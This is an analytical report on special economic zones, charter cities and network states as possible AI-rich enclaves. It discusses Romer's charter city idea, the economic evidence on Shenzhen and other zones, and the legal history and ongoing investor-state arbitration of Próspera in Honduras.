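# Charter cities, special economic zones and network states as AI-rich enclaves

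## What special jurisdictions are and why AI might concentrate in them

A special jurisdiction is a part of a country where some of the country's ordinary rules do not apply. The most common kind is the special economic zone (SEZ), where business, tax or customs rules differ from the national ones. Governments set up SEZs to attract investment, at first mostly in ports and factories and later in finance and other services. Some governments now want SEZs to attract investment in artificial intelligence (AI). Malaysia, for example, offers lower tax rates to companies working on AI in its Johor–Singapore zone, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development.

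If enough of this work gathered in one special jurisdiction, that jurisdiction would become an AI-rich enclave, where AI development, computing power or AI-run production is far denser than in the country around it. The questions are whether AI would concentrate like that and, if it did, who would govern the enclave. The candidates are the company or authority that runs the zone, the host state (the country that contains it) and sometimes a patron state, a foreign government whose protection, chips or treaties the enclave depends on.

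### Zones, free zones and charter cities

*Special Economic Zones and Investment Facilitation* notes that special economic zones have no universal definition and uses UNCTAD's, which requires a marked-out area, special tax or regulatory treatment, and some infrastructure support. In the Gulf, they are usually called free zones, and they typically allow full foreign ownership, charge low tax and have their own regulator.

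UNCTAD's latest full count, *Table 21. The Universe of Special Economic Zones (SEZs), 2018*, lists 5,383 zones, only 374 of them in developed economies. UNCTAD's *The Sustainability Practices of Special Economic Zones* (2024) still used that estimate, rounded to "more than 5400" in 145 economies, with at least 500 more announced. A higher figure of 7,000 comes from a global alliance of zone associations that UNCTAD helped to launch in 2022, described in UNCTAD's *New global alliance of special economic zones to boost development*. The alliance counts science parks as zones, so the gap between the two figures is partly due to different definitions and doesn't show that 1,600 new zones were created in a few years.

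A charter city is a new city with a special legal charter that lets it write or import much of its own law. According to the Charter Cities Institute's *FAQ* (2021), it differs from an SEZ in having the authority to reform rules across all of administration and regulation, and enough land for a real city with a varied economy. Courts also help distinguish the two, since SEZs generally lack the autonomy to set up an independent judiciary, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that assessed charter cities as a cause for donors in 2021. The organisation thought no true charter city existed yet, though it was willing to call Próspera, in Honduras, a "charter town".

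A network state, in the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's term, is an online community that buys land in many places and seeks diplomatic recognition.

### Romer's argument for charter cities

The economist Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on growth, developed the modern idea of the charter city. In his TED talk *Why the World Needs Charter Cities*, Romer (2009) asked how a poor country could escape a system of bad rules.

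Romer (2010) explained the reasoning in *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*. Technologies are ideas about how to arrange physical objects, while rules are ideas about how people deal with one another, such as land titles, patents and which side of the road to drive on. Poor countries already copy technologies, and the gains might be very large if they could copy rules too. In a question-and-answer piece for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, Romer cited an estimate that a typical worker in Haiti earns a seventh of what the same worker would earn in the United States.

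Rules are harder to copy than machines because everyone has to be persuaded or forced to accept a national reform at the same time. Romer's example was Stockholm's congestion charge. Most residents opposed it before it began, but after a seven-month trial 52 percent voted to keep it. Voters elsewhere have mostly refused to try one. Romer wanted a way to test new rules without first winning a majority or forcing anyone to accept them, and he identified two conditions that would allow this.

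Romer proposed applying the new rules on land where almost nobody lives, where they would displace no existing system and bind nobody against their will. People should be free to enter and leave, so that everyone living under the charter has chosen it. He pointed to a Gallup estimate that 700 million people would move permanently to another country if they could. Rich countries won't admit most of them, but a charter city could, and residents could leave if its rules turned out badly. The host country could see the results and copy what worked, as Romer believed China had done with the rules it tried in Shenzhen. In an interview for the NYU Development Research Institute's *Paul Romer on Charter Cities* (2009), he said the land could be in a rich country or a poor one.

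Investors in a charter city also have to trust that the current government and its successors will keep to the charter, because roads, pipes and power stations take decades to pay for themselves. Many governments can't make that promise credibly. Romer proposed a guarantor, a foreign country that would help administer the city and assure everyone that the charter would hold. In his scheme, a host country provides land, a source country provides people and a guarantor provides the assurance, though one country can play several roles. India could play all three, with its central government holding states and developers to their agreements. Brazil could be both host and guarantor for a city of Haitians.

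Romer also relied on the guarantor country, which could be Australia, for example, to address the question of democracy. Residents might not vote at first, but the officials running the police and courts would answer to voters there. Romer compared this to living in the United States on a green card, or in Hong Kong under British rule after the Second World War.

The moral case in this argument rests mostly on consent, but only the people who move in have agreed to the rules. The host country's other citizens have not, though they give up territory and may have to deal with whatever gathers at the boundary. Romer encountered this problem early. Mark Lutter, in Cato Unbound's *Local Governments Are Changing the World*, recounts that Romer met Madagascar's president in December 2008 and was making progress when protests broke out over an unrelated plan to lease a tract the size of Connecticut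 to the South Korean company Daewoo for 99 years. Guards fired on marchers, 28 people died, and the president soon resigned.

### Why later projects dropped the guarantor

Honduras became the first country to legislate for Romer's idea, but the charter-city projects that followed have mostly done without a foreign guarantor. *Why Charter Cities?*, a statement by Pronomos, an investment fund in the field, gives two reasons: host countries saw the arrangement as a threat to their sovereignty, and hardly any country wanted to be a guarantor. Even a City Journal writer who wanted to revive charter cities granted that a rich country acting as guarantor for a poor country's city "smacks of neocolonialism".

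Nobody volunteered to be a guarantor, and the reasons are easy to see in a hypothetical example from Devpolicy's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019), a charter city in Mexico guaranteed by the United States. If the city succeeded, migrants would press on its borders and shantytowns might grow up outside them. Mexico might lack the means to police the shantytowns, and the United States would have to handle the trouble from a distance, on behalf of people who are not its voters.

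The usual replacement is a partnership between a private developer and the host government, which sets up the zone and regulates it. This answers the complaint about sovereignty but gives up the part of Romer's design that was supposed to make promises believable. The economist Lant Pritchett, replying to Lutter, argued that a state with good institutions doesn't need a charter city, while a state with bad ones will plunder or undermine it. This dilemma is probably too neat, since plenty of governments are reliable in some matters and not in others. Still, a developer with no guarantor needs some other security. One possible source is investor-state arbitration, a treaty procedure in which a foreign investor can claim damages from a government before an international tribunal. The tribunal can award money, but it can't run a police force or a court in the city, as Romer's guarantor might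 have.

### How much power a zone can hold

Delegated powers are the state functions that a host government hands to a zone. The table lists them roughly in order, from those that governments give away easily to those they almost never give away. Each case is listed beside the least readily given power that matters to it.

| Delegated power | What the zone decides | Where the cases stand |
|---|---|---|
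| Customs and tax | Import duties, company and income tax | The starting point for most SEZs, including Dubai's older free zones |
| Business regulation | Who may invest, build, hire and test products, and how fast permits come | Shenzhen (built); the Abu Dhabi compute campus (under construction); Freedom Cities and computing zones in rich countries (mostly proposals); robot zones (imagined) |
| Commercial law and courts | Contracts, property and business disputes | Dubai's financial free zone (built); Próspera (built) |
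| Policing | Who keeps order and uses force | Scam compounds in Southeast Asia, in practice more than in law |
| Membership | Who belongs, and with what rights | Network states (an aspiration) |

The biggest step is from separate regulation to separate courts. An SEZ may issue permits quickly, but its tenants' disputes still go to the host country's courts. Dubai's financial centre has its own court system and commercial law modelled on London's, and the Honduran law behind Próspera allowed something similar. Pronomos describes this as the highest existing level of reform, with criminal law still national, and expects that governments may loosen criminal law as well. Some developers already want more. An opinion piece in fDi Intelligence lists legislation, administration, security and dispute resolution among their aims, all under the host's sovereignty. Its author advises several such ventures,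 so he has an interest in the trend he predicts.

The table records formal powers, so it fits two of the cases badly. The operators of a scam compound can control who enters and leaves without any legal authority to do so. A compute campus, a large site of data centres with its own power supply, may have modest legal privileges but matter far more than a zone with its own courts because of the computers it contains.

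### What AI needs and who can supply it

Developing advanced AI and using it on a large scale takes chips, electricity, land, capital, skilled people, legal permission and physical protection. Data centres also need water and data connections, according to UNCTAD. A zone can supply some of these on its own authority once its host has delegated the powers, but it depends on others for the rest.

A special jurisdiction's main attractions are permission and speed. The UK government created its AI Growth Zones to deal with slow planning decisions and delays in getting power, which it calls the biggest barriers to investment in data centres. In *Compute in America*, Datta (2025) argued that the main obstacle to building five-gigawatt computing clusters in the United States, each drawing as much power as several nuclear plants produce, is the wait for permits rather than a shortage of energy. He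 gave the example of a transmission line that took a decade to approve. If he is right, a jurisdiction that could approve a site in months would have a real advantage. But power lines also run through territory outside the zone, where its faster permits would not apply.

A zone could let driverless vehicles, robots or AI-run laboratories operate under rules that the rest of the country hasn't accepted. Those rules would apply only inside the zone, so they are most useful for activities that can happen entirely there, such as training a model or making goods for export. Companies that serve customers elsewhere have reasons to locate outside the zone. UNCTAD finds that companies often put data centres near their markets to reduce delays and comply with laws on where data must stay.

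Tax breaks are a weaker incentive than they used to be. Under the global minimum tax, large multinationals owe at least 15 percent. IISD's *Will the Global Minimum Tax Make Special Economic Zones Less Special?* explains that if a zone charges less, the company pays the difference in its parent's home country. The zone then gives up revenue without benefiting the investor. Stable law is worth more to someone building for decades, but a zone can offer it only for as long as the host leaves the zone's powers alone. Investors in AI therefore face the same problem of trust that Romer described, with more expensive equipment at risk.

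Land comes from the host, by grant or by sale under its law. Electricity usually does too, through the national grid or through the fuel and approvals for a private power station. Skilled people need visas from the host, unless it has also delegated control over entry, and they need reasons to come that a charter can't create.

So far, capital has gone to places that already had the other inputs. Announced foreign investment in AI infrastructure and related technologies rose from less than $50 billion in 2020 to almost $350 billion in 2025, according to UNCTAD. Over that period, American companies accounted for almost half of the investment, and the European Union received about 30 percent. Across all the sectors that UNCTAD treats as strategic, which include chips and critical minerals as well as AI, low-income and lower-middle-income countries received only about a tenth of the investment,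 compared with more than a fifth in other sectors. These figures cover announced investments, some of which will not go ahead. They also exclude domestic investment and don't separate zones from the rest of a country. Even so, they are a bad sign for the sort of country Romer had in mind, because a charter city on an empty coast would lack nearly all the other inputs.

An enclave may need a patron state to obtain chips and protect them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips since 2022, so an enclave abroad may need Washington's approval as well as its host's. A zone can hire guards, but it would need a state's military to defend it against an air attack, and it can't easily move a data center full of scarce chips out of danger. Theft is also a risk. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants "Special Compute Zones" in the United States, argues that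 AI companies racing one another will not pay for enough security against state-backed hackers, and that the government should offer them help with energy and permits in exchange for stricter security.

In Romer's charter city proposal, the guarantor was to take on its duties for the sake of the charter and the people living under it. A patron that supplies an enclave with chips or military protection can have just as much power over it, because it can withhold either, but the patron has made no promise to the residents.

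## Shenzhen and the evidence on economic zones

Romer's belief that a country can use a new city to copy what works elsewhere rests largely on the example of Shenzhen, just across the border from Hong Kong. Shenzhen was a town of about 30,000 people when China made it a special economic zone in 1980. According to Rethink Priorities, it had more than 12 million four decades later, although the first figure covers the old town and the second covers a much larger municipality.

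### What Beijing gave Shenzhen and what it kept

The zone began as a political compromise. After Mao's death, reformers around Deng Xiaoping wanted foreign investment, while conservatives in the Communist Party thought renting land to foreign companies amounted to selling out the country. *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2013) describes how the two sides agreed to try foreign investment in parts of four coastal cities far from the capital: Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen. Foreign firms there paid no income tax for two years, 7.5 percent for the next three and 15 percent after that, compared with 33 percent elsewhere in China. Rules on foreign exchange and land use were also looser. Local officials could try policies that were illegal elsewhere, and Shenzhen used this freedom to open China's first labour market.

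Beijing therefore delegated authority over tax, customs and much business regulation. In 1992 the national legislature also let Shenzhen pass regulations that depart from national ones. The central government kept control of the currency, the courts and the police, and the Party kept control of appointments. Control of appointments probably matters most. Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, note that the careers of regional officials depend on how well their zones do. A private developer running a charter city does not answer to a superior in this way.

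Chinese zones also did not meet Romer's condition of nearly empty land. City governments mostly built them on rural land expropriated at below-market prices, and each zone's committee then resettled the residents.

Shenzhen's economy grew by 54 percent a year between 1980 and 1984, according to Alder and colleagues, while China's grew by about 10 percent. Annual income per resident in Shenzhen rose more than a hundredfold, from $122 in 1980 to $13,196 in 2008, according to World Bank figures cited by Rethink Priorities. China's GDP per head rose about eighteenfold in dollars over the same years. Shenzhen's tiny starting point explains only part of the difference.

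### Separating the zone from the site

If a government puts zones where growth is likely anyway, the zones will look successful even if they have no effect. China chose its early sites this way. Lu and colleagues cite State Council documents that list location, industrial conditions and skilled workers as the selection criteria.

The main studies of Chinese zones deal with this by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences:

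effect = (zone areas after − zone areas before) − (other areas after − other areas before)

The subtraction removes any fixed advantage, such as a good harbour, but not one that was already making a place grow faster. The method therefore works only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the zones.

*The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) compares Chinese cities that received zones early with cities that received them later. The later cities make a better comparison than cities that never got one, because they were eventually chosen too. A later summary of the research, *Do Place-Based Policies Work* (Wang, 2019), reports that a city's own zone programme raised its foreign investment per head by 112 percent on average, while zones in neighbouring cities drew 33 percent away. Most of the investment was therefore new. But the early cities also had better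 roads, ports and telecommunications, which may have become more valuable just as China opened to trade. The method can't fully separate that from the effect of the zones.

Alder and colleagues studied total output in 276 cities from 1988 to 2010. A zone approved by the central government raised a city's GDP by about 12 percent on average and about 20 percent in the long run. The effect levelled off after about ten years, so the city ended up richer but did not keep growing faster. The most convincing check uses inland provinces, where Beijing mostly gave zones to provincial capitals as a matter of routine, so officials had less scope to choose cities that were already likely to grow. The effect also appeared there, and cities given zones showed no unusual growth just before the zones opened. Capitals may still attract money for other reasons. Satellite images of night-time light gave similar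 results, which eases the concern that local officials had inflated their GDP figures.

Lu and colleagues used much finer-grained census data on more than three million manufacturing firms. They studied provincial zones created in 2006, after the programme had spread well beyond the best coastal sites, and compared 3,963 villages inside the zones with almost 56,000 others in the same counties. After two years, the zone villages had 58 percent more capital, 35 percent more employment and 49 percent more output than the comparison group. Productivity rose by only 1.5 percent, so most of the growth came from adding firms and machines.

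The team also compared areas within a kilometre of either side of the zone boundaries, where soil, roads and access to markets should be nearly the same. This controls well for location but makes displacement a bigger problem. If a firm moves across the boundary into the zone, one side loses what the other gains, so the measured effect counts the firm twice. Lu and colleagues tested for this by excluding comparison villages within 2 kilometres of the zones, then widening the exclusion in steps to 20 kilometres, and found little sign of displacement. Wang concedes that a form that is harder to detect could remain, since an investor who would have opened a factory in another region may have opened it in the zone instead.

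Lu and colleagues estimate the programme's benefits over three years at $22.6 billion and its cost in lost tax at about $7 billion. They count landlords' higher rents as a benefit. The main cost they include is the tax concessions, so they probably overstate the net benefit of a programme that also relied on cheap expropriated land.

Neither of these last two studies shows how zone status affected Shenzhen itself. One uses data that begin in 1988, eight years after the zone was set up, and the other excludes places with older zones.

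### Zones outside China

Most zones elsewhere have been far less impressive. The World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017) examined 346 zones in 22 countries, using night-time light between 2007 and 2012 as a stand-in for output. Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, who worked on the project, published research using the same data in 2019. The typical zone grew about as fast as its country. According to Rethink Priorities' reading of the results, only 65 of the 346 clearly beat the national average, and the median zone grew slightly more slowly than its country. Tax breaks made little difference. Larger zones did better, as did zones in fairly poor areas not too far from a big city.

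This research does less than the Chinese studies to separate a zone's effect from that of its location. It compares each zone with its country and adjusts for observable features, but governments may have put zones in promising places or in struggling ones, so the bias could go either way. The sample also leaves out zones that never took off, which makes the average look better than it should. On the other hand, it includes no zone larger than 10 square kilometres, while Shenzhen's original zone covered about 300, so charter-city supporters can fairly say that nobody has tested large zones.

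The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to. A zone in a lagging district might have helped even if it grew only as fast as the country. Zones may also have had more to offer in China, where the rules outside them were unusually bad for business. Wang argues that the benefits shrink where institutions are already good and where workers and capital move freely, and expects the costs of zones in the United States and Europe to exceed the benefits. By that reasoning, a rich country's AI zone would have to offer something firms can't already get, such as a permit or a power connection.

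The findings on technology are mixed. Lu and colleagues found that capital-intensive industries gained most from Chinese zones, which typically subsidised investment, while the World Bank found that low-tech zones employing many people grew faster than high-tech ones. Compute campuses and robot factories are extremely capital-intensive, so the Chinese result suggests that subsidies could fill a zone with them. But the World Bank's result gives little reason to expect a zone to thrive because it is high-tech.

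### Hong Kong, Beijing and the sceptics' case

Sceptics think Shenzhen's success had little to do with its legal status. All four original zones were close to capital and buyers in Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan, and people in the surrounding provinces had family and trading ties with Chinese communities abroad. The urban planner Alain Bertaud, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, doubted that Romer could find even 50 very good sites for new cities worldwide. In Cato Unbound, the geographer Sarah Moser called the use of China as a model "cherry picking of the highest order". Lutter, whom she was answering, had already conceded that only Dubai had repeated China's success.

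Central backing is the other part of the case. China directed finance to the zones and built their infrastructure. Alder and colleagues found a significant effect on city GDP only when they separated zones approved by Beijing from those approved by provinces, so the rank of the sponsor seems to matter. (A provincial zone could still transform a village, as Lu and colleagues found, without showing up in the output of a whole city.)

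Location alone doesn't explain Shenzhen's growth, because Hong Kong had been next door, and much richer, for decades before 1980. The change was that Hong Kong companies could now lease land and hire workers across the border. Location can't explain the inland results either, since Alder and colleagues found that zones had almost the same effect on GDP per head in inland cities as in coastal ones.

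This reply shows that zones can work far from Hong Kong, but it doesn't explain Shenzhen's growth. A central-government zone made the average city about a fifth richer, whereas Shenzhen's income per head rose some six times as much as the country's. Zone status may have helped more in 1980, when the rest of China was still closed, and Wang finds larger benefits from early zones. Even so, the new rules most likely let Shenzhen exploit an exceptional location, and neither the rules nor the location would have done much alone.

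### How gains spread and which need workers

A host country usually wants a zone to benefit the economy outside it as well. *Are special economic zones in emerging countries a catalyst for the growth* (Frick and Rodríguez-Pose, 2019) used the same 346 zones and found that areas around fast-growing zones also grew faster, but that the effect weakened steadily with distance and reached no further than about 50 kilometres. Some of this may not be spillover, since a regional boom could raise growth in both a zone and its surroundings. Lu and colleagues found very little effect on nearby villages over two years.

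Zones can also benefit distant places through wages. Shenzhen's factories hired migrants from poorer provinces, who could send money to villages hundreds of kilometres away, and a study of light within 50 kilometres of a zone would miss this effect. Wang found that zones raised wages by more than they raised the local cost of living. If AI and robots did the work, the only wages left would be those of builders, technicians and guards. Zones also affect schooling by changing the jobs on offer. *Special Economic Zones and Human Capital Investment* found that technology zones in China encouraged teenagers to enrol in high school, while export zones discouraged it. A zone with few jobs would probably have neither effect.

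Local suppliers are less exposed when a factory automates. If it buys parts nearby, it still creates business for other firms and may push them to train staff and meet higher standards. Frick and Rodríguez-Pose point out that the gain is smaller when companies in a zone keep using their global suppliers. An AI data centre would be an extreme case, since in most countries its most expensive parts, the chips, are imported. The host could still sell it electricity, water and construction work. But if local suppliers automated too, their sales would bring profits to their owners and few wages.

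Technology spreads partly when workers learn a method in a zone and take it to another employer, and partly when local firms imitate what they see, but neither happens automatically. Frick and Rodríguez-Pose cite research finding that a skills shortage greatly limited what Mozambique learned from foreign investors, and that foreign investment in Spain was associated with higher productivity but less innovation in local firms. Economists know less about these effects in zones. *Special economic zones and innovation in developing and emerging economies* (2026) notes that most studies of zones have measured growth. In *Do China's special economic zones increase incentives to invest in R&D*, Palladini (2025) asks whether zones improved local institutions and so encouraged Chinese firms to do research.

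Automation would stop skills from spreading through people changing jobs. It might also make imitation easier, since anyone with a copy of a model or a robot's control software can run it without years of practice. But the owner would decide whether to release the software, while a worker who leaves a factory can take skills along without permission.

National adoption of a zone's reforms depends less on human labour than the other ways a zone can affect the wider economy. Beijing extended most of the zones' privileges to 14 more coastal cities in 1984 and to inland capitals in 1992, and it later legalised labour markets like Shenzhen's across the country. It is uncertain how much of China's liberalisation came from copying the zones. The period's first major reform, which let farmers keep what they grew beyond a quota, spread from Anhui and Sichuan provinces without any special economic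 zone. Rethink Priorities adds that a leader willing to approve a charter city probably already believes in its policies, so a success may change few minds.

A government could copy good rules for driverless vehicles or AI-run laboratories from a zone that employed almost nobody. But rules that made an automated zone rich would not necessarily do much for a country whose people still lived on wages. The host country could tax the zone instead, and its share of the zone's wealth would depend on the deal between them.

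### Shenzhen's AI rules and robot industry

Shenzhen now uses its lawmaking power for AI. A regulation that took effect in August 2022 allows fully autonomous vehicles to run without a driver in areas the city designates. The vehicle's owner or manager is liable for accidents that are the vehicle's fault, but can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. A broader regulation to promote the AI industry followed that November. It lets companies test and pilot low-risk products that meet advanced international standards before China has written its own standards for them. It also provides for an AI ethics committee and stricter supervision of high-risk uses. National law still applies, including the rules for generative AI that Beijing issued in 2023.

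The city has since turned to robots. In March 2025 it published a three-year plan for "embodied" AI, which controls physical machines, with a target of more than 1,200 companies and 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in related business by 2027. Shenzhen's wider robot industry, including parts suppliers, had output of about 201 billion yuan in 2024, up almost 13 percent in a year, according to the local robotics association. The humanoid-robot maker UBTech and the drone maker DJI are headquartered there. They can draw on the electronics suppliers that developed around the city's export factories, an advantage that a new zone could not create by passing a similar law.

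Shenzhen's legal lead is already small. Shanghai passed its own regulation to promote the AI industry a few weeks after Shenzhen did, and Shanghai's took effect a month before Shenzhen's.

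## Próspera in Honduras

Honduras went further than China did in Shenzhen, where local leaders could rewrite business rules but owed their jobs to the Communist Party. It let a private American company draft a zone's tax, commercial and civil law, charge a fee for governing it and profit from its land. The zone, Próspera, is on the Caribbean island of Roatán, with a second site on the mainland at La Ceiba. It is probably the closest anyone has come to building a charter city. In late 2026 it is still operating, more than four years after Congress repealed the law that authorized it and two years after the Supreme Court ruled that the law had never been valid.

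### Two attempts at a constitutional basis

Honduras had ordinary free zones before Próspera. They grew out of a 1976 scheme at Puerto Cortés, and in 2022 they held 586 companies and produced about 19 percent of exports, according to Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), the developer's main written argument in its arbitration against the state.

In early 2011 Congress amended the constitution to allow "special development regions" with their own governance, modelled on Romer's charter cities. A delegation led by the president visited Songdo, a purpose-built business district in South Korea, and invited its developer to build in Honduras, but the developer was too busy in Asia. One of the developer's executives, Tom Murcott, now sits on Honduras Próspera's board. Romer, who had been advising the government, broke with it in September 2012 after it signed an agreement with another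 developer without telling him.

Opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history hostile to the zones. In October 2012, before any region existed, the Supreme Court struck the scheme down, ruling that it violated the constitution's principles on sovereignty and the form of government. This confirmed the view of four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber. Congress removed those four judges in December. They had also just ruled against a law for purging the police, so their opposition to the zones was probably not the only reason, but the removals took away the main legal obstacle to trying again.

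Congress approved a new constitutional amendment in January 2013 and ratified it soon afterwards. A detailed law followed in September, creating Zones for Employment and Economic Development, or ZEDEs from the Spanish initials. Honduras Próspera describes this as refining the idea "into a model that could be approved by the Supreme Court". Tercera Información calls the removal of the judges a technical coup and finds little difference between the two schemes. The new scheme did specify that a ZEDE remained subject to the constitution on matters such as territory, defence, foreign relations and elections. The Supreme Court, with new judges in its constitutional chamber, upheld the scheme in 2014.

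Investors in a ZEDE could therefore point to a constitutional amendment and favourable rulings. But they could also have known that an earlier court had rejected the same basic idea and that Congress had then replaced the judges.

### Who governs the zone

Honduran officials approached Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American investment banker, in 2016. He and Gabriel Delgado, a Guatemalan entrepreneur, founded the company now called Honduras Próspera in 2017. Its investors include Silicon Valley venture funds associated with Peter Thiel and Sam Altman.

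The company needed approval from a national body, the Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices. The executive branch appointed the committee's members, and Tercera Información describes them as completely loyal to Juan Orlando Hernández. He had led Congress when it removed the judges, and was president from 2014 to 2022. An American court later sentenced him to 45 years for drug trafficking, and President Trump pardoned him in December 2025. The committee certified the zone in December 2017. In 2018 it approved Próspera's charter and appointed a technical secretary, who serves as the zone's chief executive and formally represents the Honduran state. Honduras Próspera says the first technical secretary resigned after an assassination attempt.

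Under the charter, a nine-member council makes the rules. Residents and landowners elect five members and the company appoints four. Because decisions need a two-thirds majority, the company's four members can block anything they oppose. The company's two main businesses are providing public services for a fee, which it calls "governance-as-a-service", and developing and selling land. People who move in sign a contract with the zone, so they are partly customers of its government.

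Próspera taxes companies on revenue instead of profit, at an effective rate of about 1 percent. It also takes about 5 percent of wages and 2.5 percent of retail sales. A company with $1 million in revenue and $300,000 in profit would pay about $10,000 in tax on its revenue, compared with $75,000 at Honduras's ordinary corporate rate of 25 percent. The ZEDE law gives the national government 12 percent of a zone's tax revenue, or $1,200 in this example. Honduras gains that money if the company would otherwise have stayed abroad, but loses nearly all of the $75,000 if it would have set up elsewhere in the country.

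Honduran criminal law still applies in Próspera. Contract and property disputes go by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, a Texas company whose members, according to Honduras Próspera, are Honduras Próspera itself and some retired American judges and legal experts. Experienced foreign judges might well be more predictable than local courts, but the developer partly owns the body that hears disputes in its own city, potentially including disputes over land it sells. The arbitrators also don't answer to voters anywhere, unlike the guarantor Romer proposed.

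### Choosing another country's regulations

Most businesses in Próspera need no special permission. In regulated industries, such as health care, finance and construction, a company can adopt the regulations of a country on an approved list of mostly rich ones. It can also propose its own rules for the council to approve, or operate under common law with liability insurance.

Suppose a company wants to test a new drug on volunteers and chooses Australia's rules. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the national regulator, without a full scientific review by the regulator. The company would register its choice with Próspera, buy insurance, obtain the ethics approval and recruit volunteers to fly to Roatán. If an injured volunteer brought a claim, the arbitrators would judge the company's conduct against the Australian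 standard.

The zone can copy Australia's rules but not the institutions that enforce them. Australia's regulator can inspect and stop a trial in Australia, but not on Roatán. Supervision there depends on the insurer, which wants to avoid paying claims, and on zone officials, who work for a project that earns money by attracting companies. Patients' safety therefore depends on how well these people do their jobs, which is hard to judge from the text of the Australian rules.

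Medical companies have used this freedom the most. The best-known, the American start-up Minicircle, has offered a gene therapy in Próspera that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. An AI company could use the same procedure for a driverless vehicle or a system that prescribes medicine. A company that only wanted to train a model would gain much less, since few countries require permission for that.

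### Repeal and the 2024 ruling

Xiomara Castro campaigned for president in 2021 on a promise to abolish the ZEDEs. Honduras Próspera had signed a legal stability agreement with the outgoing government that March, and the two sides amended it on 18 November, ten days before Castro won the election.

In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously for two decrees. One repealed the ZEDE law immediately. The other would have removed the zones from the constitution, but an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in two successive sessions, and Congress never held the second vote. As a result, the constitution authorised zones for more than two years without a law to govern them.

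The repeal also left open what would happen to companies already there. The developer, Honduras Próspera, lists three earlier zone schemes that Honduras repealed while protecting existing investors. In one of them, a company was still using its benefits almost 20 years later. This is one of the developer's better arguments because it compares Honduras with its own past practice. But the earlier schemes gave investors tax breaks, and a government can much more easily leave tax breaks in place until they expire than tolerate a separate legal system for decades.

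On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole ZEDE framework unconstitutional and treated it as if it had never existed, whereas an ordinary ruling would have ended the zones only from that date. This undermines any rights that investors acquired under the framework. According to Honduras Próspera, the Court acknowledged that it had never given a ruling this retroactive effect before. The company calls the Court "stacked" and says that, in a short passage on existing investors, it claims to protect their rights while denying them.

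Critics of the ZEDEs had said much the same about the court that approved them. Both sides have a point, so domestic law is a poor foundation for a project that needs decades. The company wanted protection from political change, but its legal position has shifted each time control of Congress and the courts changed.

Próspera stayed open. Honduras Próspera complains of harassment, including police forcing their way onto its property, but concedes that the government never made it stop operating.

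### What the company wants from the tribunal

Honduras Próspera and two affiliates had already filed an investor-state arbitration claim in December 2022, under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic and under their own stability agreement. The case, ARB/23/2, is before a three-member tribunal at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group.

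Honduras first argued that the companies should have gone through its own courts before going abroad. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) explains that countries that join ICSID give up that requirement unless they state otherwise. Honduras doesn't appear to have notified the centre of any such condition. Of 409 investment treaties signed between 1990 and 1997, only five contained one. The tribunal rejected the objection in February 2025. In March 2026 it also refused to split the case, so it will not consider questions about its jurisdiction in a separate phase before the main dispute.

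The company's central claim is that Honduras promised 50 years of legal stability and broke the promise. The ZEDE law guaranteed a transition of at least ten years if Congress repealed it. The 50-year figure comes from an investment treaty that Honduras later signed with Kuwait. The company, which is American, claims the same protection because the ZEDE law gave everyone operating in a zone the benefit of any better treatment that Honduras granted in an international trade agreement, and the trade agreement with the United States has a similar clause for American investors.

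The 2024 ruling weakens the part of this argument that depends on the ZEDE law, but it matters less for the part that depends on the trade agreement, since a state can't normally use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. Honduras's better defence may be that nobody could reasonably have expected 50 years of stability from a scheme with this history. The company would reply that the state spent years advertising that stability to foreign investors.

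Newspapers have generally reported the claim as almost $11 billion, about a third of Honduras's annual output when the companies filed it. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) was still using $10.7 billion in June 2026. That is no longer what the companies are asking for. The October 2025 memorial gives $10.6 billion as the average "intrinsic value" of the business plan, had Honduras let the company carry it out. The damages come from a different calculation:

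damages = value of the businesses without the repeal − their actual value
= $1.69 billion − $63.7 million
≈ $1.63 billion

The companies' main request is for the tribunal to order Honduras to restore their rights for the full period and compensate them for losses up to that point. They want the $1.63 billion only if the tribunal does not order this. They also want $1 million in moral damages for threats and harassment, plus legal costs and interest on any award.

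The $1.63 billion claim is still between 4 and 5 percent of Honduras's annual output, and roughly ten times the $166 million the company says it has raised. Most of the difference is profit the company expected to make. Tribunals have often been reluctant to award lost profits to young businesses with no record of profit, so an award could be much smaller even if Honduras loses. It could also be smaller if the tribunal thinks the project would have struggled anyway.

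### A new government that disagrees with itself

Nasry Asfura, from the party that created the ZEDEs, became president in January 2026, and his government has been friendlier to foreign investors in general. Castro's government had withdrawn Honduras from ICSID in 2024, which did not affect cases already under way. ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026) reported on 17 July that the new government had ratified Honduras's return. Membership resumed on 16 August, after almost two years. The government hopes this will raise investors' confidence, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

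Also on 17 July, the economic development minister, Eddy Ordóñez, signed an agreement with Próspera's technical secretary, Jorge Colindres. In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran broadcaster Radio Progreso, Pineda (2026) reports that the agreement recognises the zone as an intermediary with international investors. Pineda concludes that Próspera will now represent Honduras in economic matters. That seems to go too far, since an intermediary can help find investors without acting for the state. Pineda also asks why the president is giving legitimacy to something the Supreme Court has ruled unconstitutional. The question is fair, because Colindres's office exists only under the law that the Court annulled.

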